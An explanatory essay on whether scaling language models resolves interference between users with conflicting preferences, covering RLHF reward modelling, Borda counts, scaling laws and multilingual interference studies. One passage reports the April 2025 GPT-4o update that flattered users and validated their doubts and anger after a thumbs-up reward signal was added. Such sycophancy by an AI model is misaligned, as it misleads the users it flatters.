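# Does a larger model stop users with conflicting preferences from interfering with one another?

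## How one model learns from many users, and two ways they can interfere

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Companies usually train one in two stages, first on a vast body of writing and then on people's judgments of its answers, and the same network then serves every user. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, send it the same prompt: "I want to quit my job and write a novel. Is that a good idea?" Ana wants a blunt verdict in two sentences, while Ben wants a long, gentle reply that takes the plan seriously before discussing his savings. If the prompt is the network's only input, it cannot distinguish Ana from Ben, so training that improves its answers for Ana may well make them worse for Ben.

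OpenAI faced a version of this problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that users of ChatGPT, which 700 million people used each week, found the new model colder than the old one, and that their outcry led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. Not everyone had liked GPT-4o's manner, though. Some users wanted humour and emojis while others wanted "cold logic", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Promises a ‘Warmer’ GPT-5 After User Backlash*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised an update that would be warmer "but not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", in a post that The Independent quoted. By writing "to most users", he conceded that a single personality for everyone will annoy some people. He added that the company really needed more customization for each user.

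Whether a larger network would help depends on how users come to interfere in the first place, and that begins with the training data.

### From many people's choices to one score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey how it turns many judgments into one. Annotators read a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers pool the marks and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

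P(a preferred to b, given x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the answers, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the answer the annotator chose. The loss is large for a confident wrong prediction and log 2, about 0.69, for a 50% prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

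The formula has no term for the annotator. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model as input. Its example is an imaginary college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Comparisons record which answer each person preferred but not how much it mattered to them, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

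If 60 of 100 annotators share Ana's taste for blunt answers and 40 share Ben's for gentle ones, and all of them compare the same blunt answer with the same gentle one, the best fit predicts "blunt" with probability 0.6. The blunt answer then scores log(60/40), or about 0.41 points, higher than the gentle one. With an even split, the two scores are equal. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tie between a user who likes formal answers and one who likes casual answers, and concludes that the shared score satisfies neither.

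With more than two answers, the highest score can go to an answer that most people rank below another. Siththaranjan and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues both show that, given unlimited data and a free choice of score for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. This is a measure from voting theory, the average probability that people prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. For example, suppose a third answer is frank but kind, and 55% of annotators rank the three as blunt, frank-but-kind, gentle, while the other 45% rank them as frank-but-kind, gentle, blunt. The blunt answer wins 55% of its comparisons against each rival. The frank-but-kind answer wins 45% against blunt and 100% against gentle, an average of 72.5%, so it gets the highest score even though a majority prefers the blunt answer to it. Halpern and colleagues note the standing complaint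 that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones. They also report that many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training, which would remove the preferences of a 40% minority from the data for that pair.

### From the score to the assistant

The reward model's scores guide the further training of the language model that users talk to. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT by fine-tuning a base model on examples of ideal responses, then having it write responses to prompts, rating them, and updating the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals with different weights, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, so "one reward model" simplifies what a large company does. But a single signal can still pool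 feedback from many users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company believes that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

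Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(k·r), where r is the answer's score and k sets how hard the training pushes toward high scores. If the blunt and gentle answers in the 60–40 example started out equally likely, then with k = 1 the odds in favour of blunt become 1.5 to 1, the same as the split among the annotators. With k = 10 they become about 58 to 1, so the assistant almost always answers in the way Ana likes, even though the annotators were fairly closely divided.

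Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The comparisons still come from many people at once.

### Measuring interference

Interference is the loss that a task or a group of users suffers because developers also trained the model on others. Some papers call it negative transfer. The usual measure comes from work on machine translation, where one network handles many pairs of languages. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, define it for a given task as

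I = (L_alone − L_joint) / L_alone

L_alone is the test loss on a task for a model trained only on that task, and L_joint is the loss on the same task for a model trained on all the tasks. If L_alone is 2.0 and L_joint is 2.2, I is −0.1 because sharing the network raised the loss by 10%. Negative values mean interference, and positive values mean that the other tasks helped, which Shaham and colleagues call synergy.

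A group of users can take the place of a language pair, but the measure is only as good as its baseline. In PRISM, a dataset for research on personal preferences, Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user. A reward model trained on one user's conversations will be poor, so the joint model may beat it simply because it has seen more data, even while other people's preferences make its scores less accurate for that user. A positive I for a single user is therefore weak evidence that the users have stopped interfering.

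### What size can reduce and what it leaves

Loss falls with the size of a network in a fairly regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and fitted their losses with a formula that is now standard:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

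N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A, B, α and β are positive constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs. A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the added loss from training it for a finite time on a finite sample. These terms shrink toward zero as N and D grow, respectively.

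L₀ does not change. It is the loss of an ideal predictor with unlimited parameters and data, and it is above zero because text is not fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", the next word may be "tea" or "coffee", and the best any predictor can do is assign each word the correct probability.

In the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, L₀ is about 1.69. For Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is about 0.09 and the data term about 0.14, for a total of 1.92. A network ten times larger, trained on the same data, would lower that total by only about 0.05. These values are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of the original data, found a significantly different fit, notably for L₀.

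L₀ also depends on what the input contains, which matters for Ana and Ben. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the constant as an estimate of the data's entropy, or how unpredictable the data are in themselves. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) writes it as H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the output Y that remains when the input X is known. If the input lacks information relevant to the output, adding parameters does not supply it. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as missing information that somebody could supply, unlike judgments of taste that have no fixed value even in principle.

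Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to the prediction of ordinary text, so the same exponents may not hold for reward models trained on comparisons. The loss of a reward model can still be divided into a part that shrinks with model size and a remainder that depends on the input, and that division is the part of the law we need here.

### Too little room, or opposite demands

Users can interfere with one another in two ways. The network can be too small for all of them, which adds to the A/N^α term, or they can want different outputs for the same input, which adds to L₀.

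Capacity competition is interference that arises because a model lacks room, even when its users want compatible things. For example, a small network might have room for only three features, which are patterns it can detect and use. Nine in ten of its training examples come from people who ask about cooking, and one in ten from people who ask about Estonian grammar. Cooking needs three features, which reduce the error on a cooking question by 4, 2 and 1 units. Grammar needs one, which reduces the error on a grammar question by 4. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified network that the lowest overall loss comes from keeping the features with the largest product of frequency and usefulness. Those products are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.9 for cooking, and 0.4 for grammar. The grammar feature therefore drops out, although the same network would have learned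 it easily from the grammar questions alone. With room for a fourth feature, the network could meet both groups' needs.

Translation shows the same pattern at a realistic scale. In one of their settings, Shaham and colleagues saw severe interference at 11 and 44 million parameters and none at 176 million. They put a tag in front of every sentence to name the target language, so the inputs differ even when the same English sentence has to be translated into French in one training example and Czech in another. Without the tag, the same input would require two incompatible outputs.

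Ana and Ben have no tag, so their comparisons are contradictory targets, training examples that demand opposite outputs for an identical input. Suppose half of the annotators share Ana's taste and half share Ben's, and each annotator picks the kind of answer they like 90% of the time. A reward model trained on either group alone can reach an average loss of about 0.33. An unconditioned model is a joint model whose inputs include the prompt and the answers but nothing about the user. Its training labels split evenly, so it minimizes its loss by giving both answers the same score. The resulting loss of 0.69 is the loss floor, the lowest average error that any model can reach with those inputs. The measure of interference is −1.1 for each group.

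Either kind of interference can produce a negative value of I. Researchers can find out which one did by varying the network's size or its input, though changing the input can also turn one kind into the other. If the input includes Ana's name when she is the one asking, the two prompts are no longer identical and each has its own target. The remaining problem is having enough parameters and data to learn both. Giving the model this information is called conditioning. A profile, a record of past choices or a habit of phrasing can also serve as a user signal, if it helps distinguish one user from another.

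There are three views on whether a larger model stops users with conflicting preferences from interfering with one another. Those who expect it to can point to networks in which tasks interfered when the network was small and stopped interfering when it grew, and they see no reason why users' preferences should behave differently from languages. Others say size won't help, because a network that receives the same input from Ana and Ben must draw its reply to each from the same probability distribution, however many parameters it has. A third view is that Ana and Ben may be less opposed than their labels suggest. They chose between the replies they were shown, and a more capable model might write a new one that both would accept.

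## The case that scale removes interference

The best argument for scale starts with why a small network serves a minority badly, because the cause can be used to work out how large a network must be before the problem fades. Researchers have also seen interference shrink, and sometimes turn into mutual help, in larger networks for translation, speech and general text. A few measurements seem to contradict this, but most are of something other than the loss a group suffers from sharing a network.

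### Why a wider network has room for a minority

The rule that excluded Estonian grammar from a three-feature network comes from a simple model that Huang and colleagues solved exactly. In the model, several tasks share an encoder, a layer that extracts features from the input. The encoder's width N is the number of features it can hold. Each task also has its own decoder, which turns those features into that task's answers. The encoder holds the N features with the highest product of frequency and strength, which Huang and colleagues call utility.

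Suppose 95% of the training data come from a majority of users and 5% from a minority. Each group needs its own long list of features, and the jth feature on each list removes 1/j² units of error for that group. Weighting this by the group's share of the data gives the feature's utility. The majority's first five utilities are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the minority's begin at 0.05. In a network of width 4, all four places go to majority features. At width 5, the minority's first feature is included because its utility of 0.05 exceeds the 0.038 of the majority's fifth. The minority's second feature is not included until width 10.

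A group's error is the total strength of the features that the network lacks, so the same rule gives the errors below.

| Network width | Majority features held | Minority features held | Minority's error | Minority's error in its own network of that width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.64 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 82 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Sharing a network adds 1.42 units to the minority's loss at width 4, but only about 0.04 at width 100. At width 100 the minority holds 18 of the 100 places while supplying only 5% of the data, because the features that the majority still lacks are worth very little. The interference persists in proportion, since the minority's error at that width is still about five times what its own network would achieve. But the groups in this example have no features in common, so neither can help the other, and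 their data is fully predictable. In a language model, both losses include the constant L₀, so a gap that shrinks toward zero also becomes negligible in proportion.

It isn't enough for the best encoder to have a place for the minority, since training also has to find that encoder. From each batch of examples, training computes a gradient, which shows how small changes to the parameters would affect the loss, and then takes a small step that lowers it. Minority examples are scarce, and between them the majority's gradients keep moving the same parameters. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how hard the common tasks can push:

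size of the majority's gradient ≤ 2 √(u₁ · δ)

Here u₁ is the majority's highest utility, and δ is the total utility of the majority features that the network has not yet learned. In the example, the limit is about 0.89 when the network holds four majority features and 0.21 when it holds 82. Once the network has learned the common tasks, their gradients become small and stop overwriting the rare ones. A network of width 4 never reaches that stage. A batch of minority examples may replace the majority's fourth feature with the minority's first, but later training restores the majority's feature because its utility is higher (0.059 against 0.05).

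Huang and colleagues observed this cycle in small networks trained on mixtures of 32 tasks. In one test, they withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time, then returned it in a batch large enough to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned part of the task from each batch and forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving.

The narrow networks' losses had stopped improving, and training them for up to ten times as long made no difference. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.23 above L₀, so a network whose size term alone exceeds 0.23 could never match it, even with unlimited text. If rare preferences are among the things a small network fails to learn, a larger network will help, but more comparisons of the same kind will not.

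### Rare tasks in language models

Regression problems with lists of features are very different from conversation, so Huang and colleagues repeated the test in language models. They trained networks of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, using the open OLMo training pipeline, and mixed in artificial tasks at frequencies they controlled. One task was to compare two symbols according to an order the network had to discover. The other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Each example was two tokens from a fixed set of 100 arbitrary tokens, followed by the answer. They kept half of the 10,000 possible examples for testing, so a network that had only memorized the training half would fail.

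Tasks ranged in frequency from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger networks learned tasks that were too rare for the smaller ones, and they did better on both held-out examples and those they had seen. Spacing mattered here too. For the same total number of examples, the networks had a higher loss on the comparison task when a hundred examples came together every hundred batches than when one came in every batch.

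The researchers then measured how much ordinary text disturbed the comparison task. In the neurons that mattered most to the task, they compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. At 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. At 1 billion, it was less than 0.0001 from zero, with a spread of 0.02.

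An average similarity of 0.10 indicates slight agreement, which would not usually be called interference. Huang and colleagues attribute the interference to chance collisions, since the small network's similarities varied widely from one batch to the next. On that reading, ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons that the task relied on because the network was small, not because the text opposed the task. The measurement covers one artificial task and a selected group of neurons, and the experiments stop at 4 billion parameters, so it supports the proposed mechanism but does not establish it for the assistants people use.

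Huang and colleagues also suggest that showing a network more examples of a rare task may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the network. In the 95–5 example, raising the minority's share of the data to 6% would lift the utility of its first feature to 0.06, just above that of the majority's fourth, so a network of width 4 would include that feature. But developers need to know which users are being neglected before they can reweight the data for them, while a larger network can help groups that nobody has identified.

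### What happened when researchers enlarged the networks

Translation researchers had documented the main pattern by 2022. Shaham and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on data that was one-fifth English–Spanish. Interference was severe at 11 and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million, and at 704 million the other languages clearly helped. They also tried smaller shares of English–Spanish. With 3.8 million English–Spanish sentence pairs and 32 times as much data in other languages, a share of about 3%, the largest network's loss on Spanish was over 10% lower than that of a network trained on Spanish alone.

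This number is encouraging for minorities, but the baseline is easy to beat because a network trained only on 3.8 million pairs is short of data. The worst interference in these experiments fell on language pairs that had plenty of their own data but shared a small network with even more data from elsewhere. Those pairs had the least to gain from sharing. The minority in the 95–5 example suffers because Huang and colleagues assume unlimited data in their model, so every group is compared with a strong network of its own.

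Shaham and colleagues also looked for other causes of interference. With its full 15.2 million sentence pairs, Spanish did about equally well alongside French or Chinese, although it is much more closely related to French. It also made little difference whether the same amount of other data came from one language or fourteen. Interference depended on the size of the network, the amount of Spanish data and its share of the total. The 176-million-parameter network with 15.2 million Spanish examples passed from interference to benefit at the same point as the 44-million-parameter network with a quarter as many. A company that enlarges its network and its data in step may therefore find that users interfere with one another about as much as before.

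Larger networks also needed less oversampling of small languages, meaning those with little training data. Developers often oversample these by drawing each language with a probability proportional to its share of the data raised to the power 1/T. With T = 1, the shares stay the same. For a 95–5 split, T = 2 raises the minority to about 19% of the training examples and T = 5 raises it to 36%. In the two smaller networks, a higher T usually improved results for the small languages but worsened them for the large ones. In the two larger networks, values of 3 or more made the results worse, and T = 1 or 2 was often better for both groups than the customary value of 5.

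A similar crossover appeared in speech recognition in 2022. Small networks trained jointly on many languages and on translation transcribed English less accurately than English-only networks trained with the same amount of computation on English. The joint networks improved more with size, and the largest transcribed English more accurately than their English-only counterparts.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) tested for interference in general language modelling, with 774 training runs on networks of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To score how one language affects another, the researchers trained one network on the target language alone and another on equal parts of the target and a second language. If the bilingual network needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, it has read as much of the target language as the monolingual network, and the score is 0. If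 it needs two and a half times as many, the second language has interfered, and the score is −0.5. As the networks grew, the scores of interfering pairs moved closer to zero and those of helpful pairs improved modestly.

The scores had not all reached zero at 2 billion parameters. Language pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 at that size, and pairs that do not averaged −0.39. Urdu and Pashto had significantly negative scores with every other language in the comparison. Longpre and colleagues measured only some of these pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training runs. The scores also describe how fast a network learns, so a negative score need not mean a worse network at the end. Even with these caveats, the results show that interference diminished with size, but not that it disappeared.

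The same study asks how much larger a network must be to take in more languages. Longpre and colleagues fitted the loss on each language with an extended version of the usual law:

L = L₀ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, and D is the number of training tokens in the language in question. They found φ = 0.11, so each added language uses some of the network's capacity, and ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own because the others help. To quadruple the number of languages without making any of them worse, a developer would need a network 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or about 32% less text per language. Networks trained on many languages still needed more computation than single-language ones to reach the same loss. The difference was greatest for English, which gains less from other languages than they gain from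 it.

If groups of users behaved like languages, the law would imply that a thousand times as many groups need a network only about five times as large, with roughly 150 times as much data. This is a long extrapolation, because Longpre and colleagues fitted the law to mixtures of at most 50 languages, and none of their networks was a reward model trained on mixed preferences. But the analogy has some merit, because people who disagree about tone still want correct facts, working code and readable sentences. A network that has learned those things from everyone should have more capacity left for the preferences that differ.

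### Conflicts and forgetting that did not shrink

A popular explanation of interference is gradient conflict, where the parameter change that helps one task harms another. Researchers usually count a conflict whenever the cosine similarity of two tasks' gradients is negative. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) found that gradients conflict almost as often in larger networks as in smaller ones, although they should conflict less often if larger networks interfere less.

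Researchers trained image networks of various widths and depths on pairs of tasks or pairs of image types, and compared each with a network of the same size trained on one of the two. Joint training tended to look better as the networks grew. With photographs and sketches, for instance, it was worse than separate training in smaller networks but better in larger ones. Network size barely affected how often conflicts occurred. Settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. On Taskonomy, a collection of visual prediction tasks, the variance in conflict frequency across learning rates was more than 25 times the variance across network widths. Conflicts also became more common late in training, while the loss was still falling.

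Large language models may have few conflicts to begin with. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked the gradients of a 1-billion-parameter network trained on six languages and a 750-million-parameter one trained on six kinds of English text. The similarity between gradients seldom fell below −0.1 for different languages and was mostly positive for different kinds of English text. Li and colleagues say conflicts are more common in vision and in small language models. However, they show these measurements at only one size in each setting, so the results don't establish that size explains the difference. The similarity of the tasks could also explain it, since predicting the next word in German has more in common with predicting it in English than many pairs of visual tasks have with each other.

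Removing conflicts does not reliably help, so the disagreement about them matters less than it seems. Li and colleagues found that PCGrad, a method that removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's, did about as well as ordinary mixing in their language models, where there was little conflict to remove. Royer and colleagues tried PCGrad on a narrow network that recognized objects in six styles of image. Average accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 46.8% for averaging the losses, although PCGrad was not designed for that kind of problem.

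Counting conflicts also ignores the size of the gradients, which is the subject of Huang and colleagues' theorem. Suppose the minority's gradient has length 1, the majority's has length 4, and their cosine similarity is −0.5. Training follows their sum. For a small step, the improvement for the minority is proportional to 1² + (1 × 4 × −0.5) = −1, so its loss rises. Now suppose the network has learned most of what the majority wants, and the majority's gradient has shrunk to 0.25 at the same angle. The figure becomes 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and the minority's loss falls. Both steps count as conflicts, but only the first harms the minority. Larger networks could interfere less in this way even if the number of conflicts stayed the same. This is a conjecture, but it fits both sets of results.

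Royer and colleagues also report that where joint training beat separate training on new images, it generally did not do so on the training images. They conclude that the second dataset mainly guards against overfitting, which is learning quirks of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Some of the benefit of joint training therefore comes from better generalization and does not show that the tasks have stopped competing. Advocates of scale can fairly reply that a user can be better off overall even if other people's tastes still make some of her answers worse.

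The case for scale is weaker for forgetting. Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning Under Language Shift*, trained networks of 126 million, 356 million and 1.3 billion parameters on English and then on Danish, Icelandic or Norwegian, one language at a time. Training on Icelandic straight after English raised the loss on English by 0.98 in the smallest network and by 1.10 in the largest. Training on Danish instead lowered the loss on English at both sizes. The larger networks were better at every language, but size hardly changed which languages they forgot or how much they forgot.

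The order of training probably explains the difference. In the account that Huang and colleagues give, a wide network keeps a rare task because examples of it return before later training has erased it. English examples did not return once Gogoulou and colleagues had moved on to Icelandic, apart from stray English passages in the new text, so there was little to restore what the network lost. Their own baselines support this reading, since they also trained networks on all four languages at once:

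| Language | 126M, trained alone | 126M, trained jointly | 1.3B, trained alone | 1.3B, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 2.60 | 2.84 | 2.20 | 2.26 |
| Icelandic | 2.55 | 2.69 | 2.14 | 2.05 |
| Norwegian | 3.11 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.61 |

The extra loss from joint training fell from 0.24 to 0.06 for Danish and from 0.18 to 0.04 for Norwegian, and for Icelandic it became a gain. So in one study, with the same languages and the same kind of network, a larger size reduced interference when the network learned the languages together but did little to prevent forgetting when it learned them one after another. This matters for assistants because companies train them in stages and keep updating them. A developer who hopes that scale will protect a minority has to keep the minority's examples in the training data. If an update uses only the most active users' feedback, a larger network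 may forget other users' preferences as readily as a smaller one.

### How the networks could tell the tasks apart

The experiments also have in common that the network had a way to distinguish the tasks, as is usual when a network is trained on several of them. The translation networks of Shaham and colleagues received language tags, and the speech networks received special tokens for the language and for the choice between transcription and translation. Royer and colleagues gave each task its own output layer, both for Taskonomy and for a set of face photographs, so the same photograph could produce an answer about age from one layer and about hair colour from another. The simple model of Huang and colleagues has a separate decoder for every task. Their language models had no separate decoders, but the artificial examples were recognisable because they consisted of arbitrary tokens in combinations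 that ordinary text would rarely contain.

Networks that read plain text in several languages can work without a language tag. A sentence that opens with "Die" may be German or English, but the next word or two will usually show which. In the image-style experiments, a sketch looks different from a photograph, and confusing the two would not cause serious errors because the correct label for the object is the same in both.

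The tasks also did not contradict one another once the network could identify which one it had. A French translation of an English sentence does not make the Czech translation wrong. Li and colleagues assume this in the small example that motivates their method, where two tasks depend on different parameters and a single setting gives both their lowest possible loss. They present its existence as reflecting how much large models can express. The assumption is reasonable for Spanish and Chinese, or for sketches and photographs, and probably for many users too. A lawyer who wants citations and a parent who wants a bedtime story seldom send the same prompt, and a larger network should serve both more easily.

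Ana and Ben did send the same prompt, and the reply that suits one is the reply the other would reject.

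## Why no amount of capacity can satisfy opposite demands on the same input

A trained network is a fixed function of its input, so when Ana and Ben send the same input, a network of any size must draw its replies to both from the same probabilities. Suppose the assistant gives the blunt reply with probability p. Ana then gets the kind of reply she wants with probability p, and Ben gets his with probability at most 1 − p. These probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, whereas an assistant that also received their names could reach 100% for each. The experiments in which interference disappeared don't contradict this limit, because their inputs or output layers distinguished the tasks.

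### Disagreement is part of the loss floor

The same argument applies to reward models, and there it can be made quantitative. Let Y be the annotator's choice, X the prompt together with the two answers, and U the user who is choosing. An unconditioned model assigns each choice a probability Q(Y | X). If P(Y | X) is the true proportion of users who make that choice, the model's average loss is

L = H(Y | X) + KL(P ‖ Q)

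The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over inputs, is the loss added when the predicted proportions differ from the true ones. When they match, this term is zero and the remaining loss is H(Y | X), the L₀ of the scaling law. Training can reduce only the divergence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* identifies this divergence as approximately the part of the loss that shrinks with scale.

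If the model also receives U, its floor is H(Y | X, U). This can't be higher than H(Y | X), because extra information never increases entropy, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes. The difference between the two floors is the mutual information between the choice and the user:

I(Y; U | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, U)

(This I is the standard symbol for mutual information, not the interference measure.) It is zero only if, for every prompt and pair of answers, all users choose at the same rates. For an unconditioned model, the constant in the scaling law is therefore

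L₀ = H(Y | X, U) + I(Y; U | X)

The first part comes from each user's own inconsistency, such as a slip or a change of mood, and the second comes from disagreement between users. A larger network only gets closer to L₀, so it predicts more accurately how the users as a whole will split.

Some of the loss floor may remain even when the model has all the relevant information about the user. If a firm needs a lower loss than a task's subjective component allows, Majumdar advises it to redefine the task so that the automated part excludes that component.

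### A 70–30 split

Suppose 70% of users choose answer a over answer b with probability 0.9, and the other 30% choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so an ideal unconditioned model predicts 0.66 for everyone, with a loss of 0.925 bits. One bit, or 0.69 in the units used so far, is the loss of a 50% prediction. A model that also receives the user's group predicts 0.9 or 0.1, with a loss of 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.456 bits, is the mutual information, so disagreement makes up about half of L₀.

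| | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in bits, unconditioned | 0.695 | 1.461 | 0.925 |
| Loss in bits, conditioned | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Correct predictions, unconditioned | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Correct predictions, conditioned | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The minority would have a lower loss, 1 bit, with a model that gave both options equal probability in every comparison. The interference measure is about −2.1 for the minority and −0.5 for the majority. Sharing the model raises the minority's loss by 0.992 bits and the majority's by 0.226 bits. Weighted by group size, these increases average 0.456 bits, which equals the mutual information. For ideal models in general, I(Y; U | X) is the average increase in users' loss from sharing an unconditioned model.

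The model has these accuracies because it must predict the same winner for both groups. Predicting *a* matches 90% of the majority's choices and 10% of the minority's, and predicting *b* reverses the figures.

L₀ averages over every comparison in the data, though, so it can stay low despite a split like this. If one comparison in ten were contested in this way and users chose at the same rates in the rest, disagreement would add only about 0.05 bits to the average loss. A developer might reasonably ignore that, but the model would still be wrong about 90% of the minority's choices in the contested comparisons.

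### From a 66% choice to a 99.9% reply

A reward model that predicts 0.66 must score a above b by log(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66 points. (It is a coincidence that this gap matches the pooled rate.) The model would have put a ahead by 2.20 points if trained only on the majority, and b ahead by the same amount if trained only on the minority.

Developers then train the assistant to increase this score. Suppose that a and b start out equally likely and that the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1 (k = 10 in Halpern and colleagues' formula). The odds in favour of a become e^6.63, or about 760 to 1, so about 99.9% of the assistant's answers are a, even though nearly a third of users prefer b.

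With a heavier penalty, at k = 1, the replies would again match the annotators' split, here 66% to 34%, but the assistant would pick each reply at random, regardless of who was asking. Members of the majority would get b in about a third of their conversations, and members of the minority would still get a in about two-thirds of theirs.

### The score is not the average of what people want

A single score doesn't record how much the answers are worth to people on average, which might have made it defensible. Weighting the two groups' own gaps by their size gives 0.7 × 2.20 − 0.3 × 2.20 = 0.88 points, but training produced 0.66. The logistic curve flattens toward its ends, so a strong preference changes the choice rate less than proportionally, and averaging choice rates therefore gives a different result from averaging preferences.

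In this example the gap has the right sign but the wrong size. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking of answers is also correct if the hidden context acts like independent noise of the same kind on every answer. The ranking can be wrong when people differ about particular answers, as the students did about the Pell Grant. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility (the average value of an answer to the users) from comparisons that omit the hidden context, even with unlimited data.

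Very different populations can produce the same comparisons. Suppose that 75% of users choose a 88% of the time, while the other 25% strongly prefer b and choose a only 0.1% of the time. The pooled rate is again 0.66, but the average gap in value is now 0.75 × 1.99 − 0.25 × 6.91 = −0.23, so b is better on average. An unconditioned model would receive the same labels in the same proportions from either population, so a larger model would have no more information than a small one for distinguishing them. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises even with one prompt and two answers, unless the probability of a choice rises linearly with the difference in value.

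Sharing one score also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the earlier example with three answers, 55% of annotators ranked the blunt answer first and the frank-but-kind one second, but the frank-but-kind answer got the highest score. If those annotators had claimed to prefer the gentle answer to the frank-but-kind one, the blunt answer would have won with a Borda count of 55%, ahead of 50% for gentle and 45% for frank-but-kind.

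*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when the features of the comparisons follow a normal distribution, training with the standard loss recovers a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average variance of their choices, so the people who care most or know most get the least weight, because their choices vary least. If a user picks one answer with probability q, the variance is q(1 − q), which is 0.24 for someone who picks their preferred answer 60% of the time, 0.09 at 90%, and 0.01 at 99%.

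In one example, 70% of users slightly prefer an option, valuing it at 1 relative to the alternative, and 30% strongly oppose it, valuing it at −M. If M is 10, the first group picks the option 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so it is chosen 51% of the time overall. Training therefore gives the option the higher score, even though its average value is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. The overall rate stays above 50% however large M becomes.

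Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the logarithmic loss with one that counts how often the higher-scored answer lost. They prove that the resulting scores rank answers by average utility if users' preferences are symmetric about the mean, meaning that users who value an answer more than average by a given amount are as common as users who value it less by that amount. Their 70–30 example is not symmetric. Just over half of its choices favour the option, so the new loss would also rank it first.

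The test of the method used 200 simulated people, built from real interviewees' answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one response to another, using 43,834 pairs from a public comparison dataset. The standard method's scores disagreed with the true average on 12% of pairs, and the new method's on 8%. The error in direction fell from 63° to 41°. These are sizeable gains from a small change to the loss, and they held even though the simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption.

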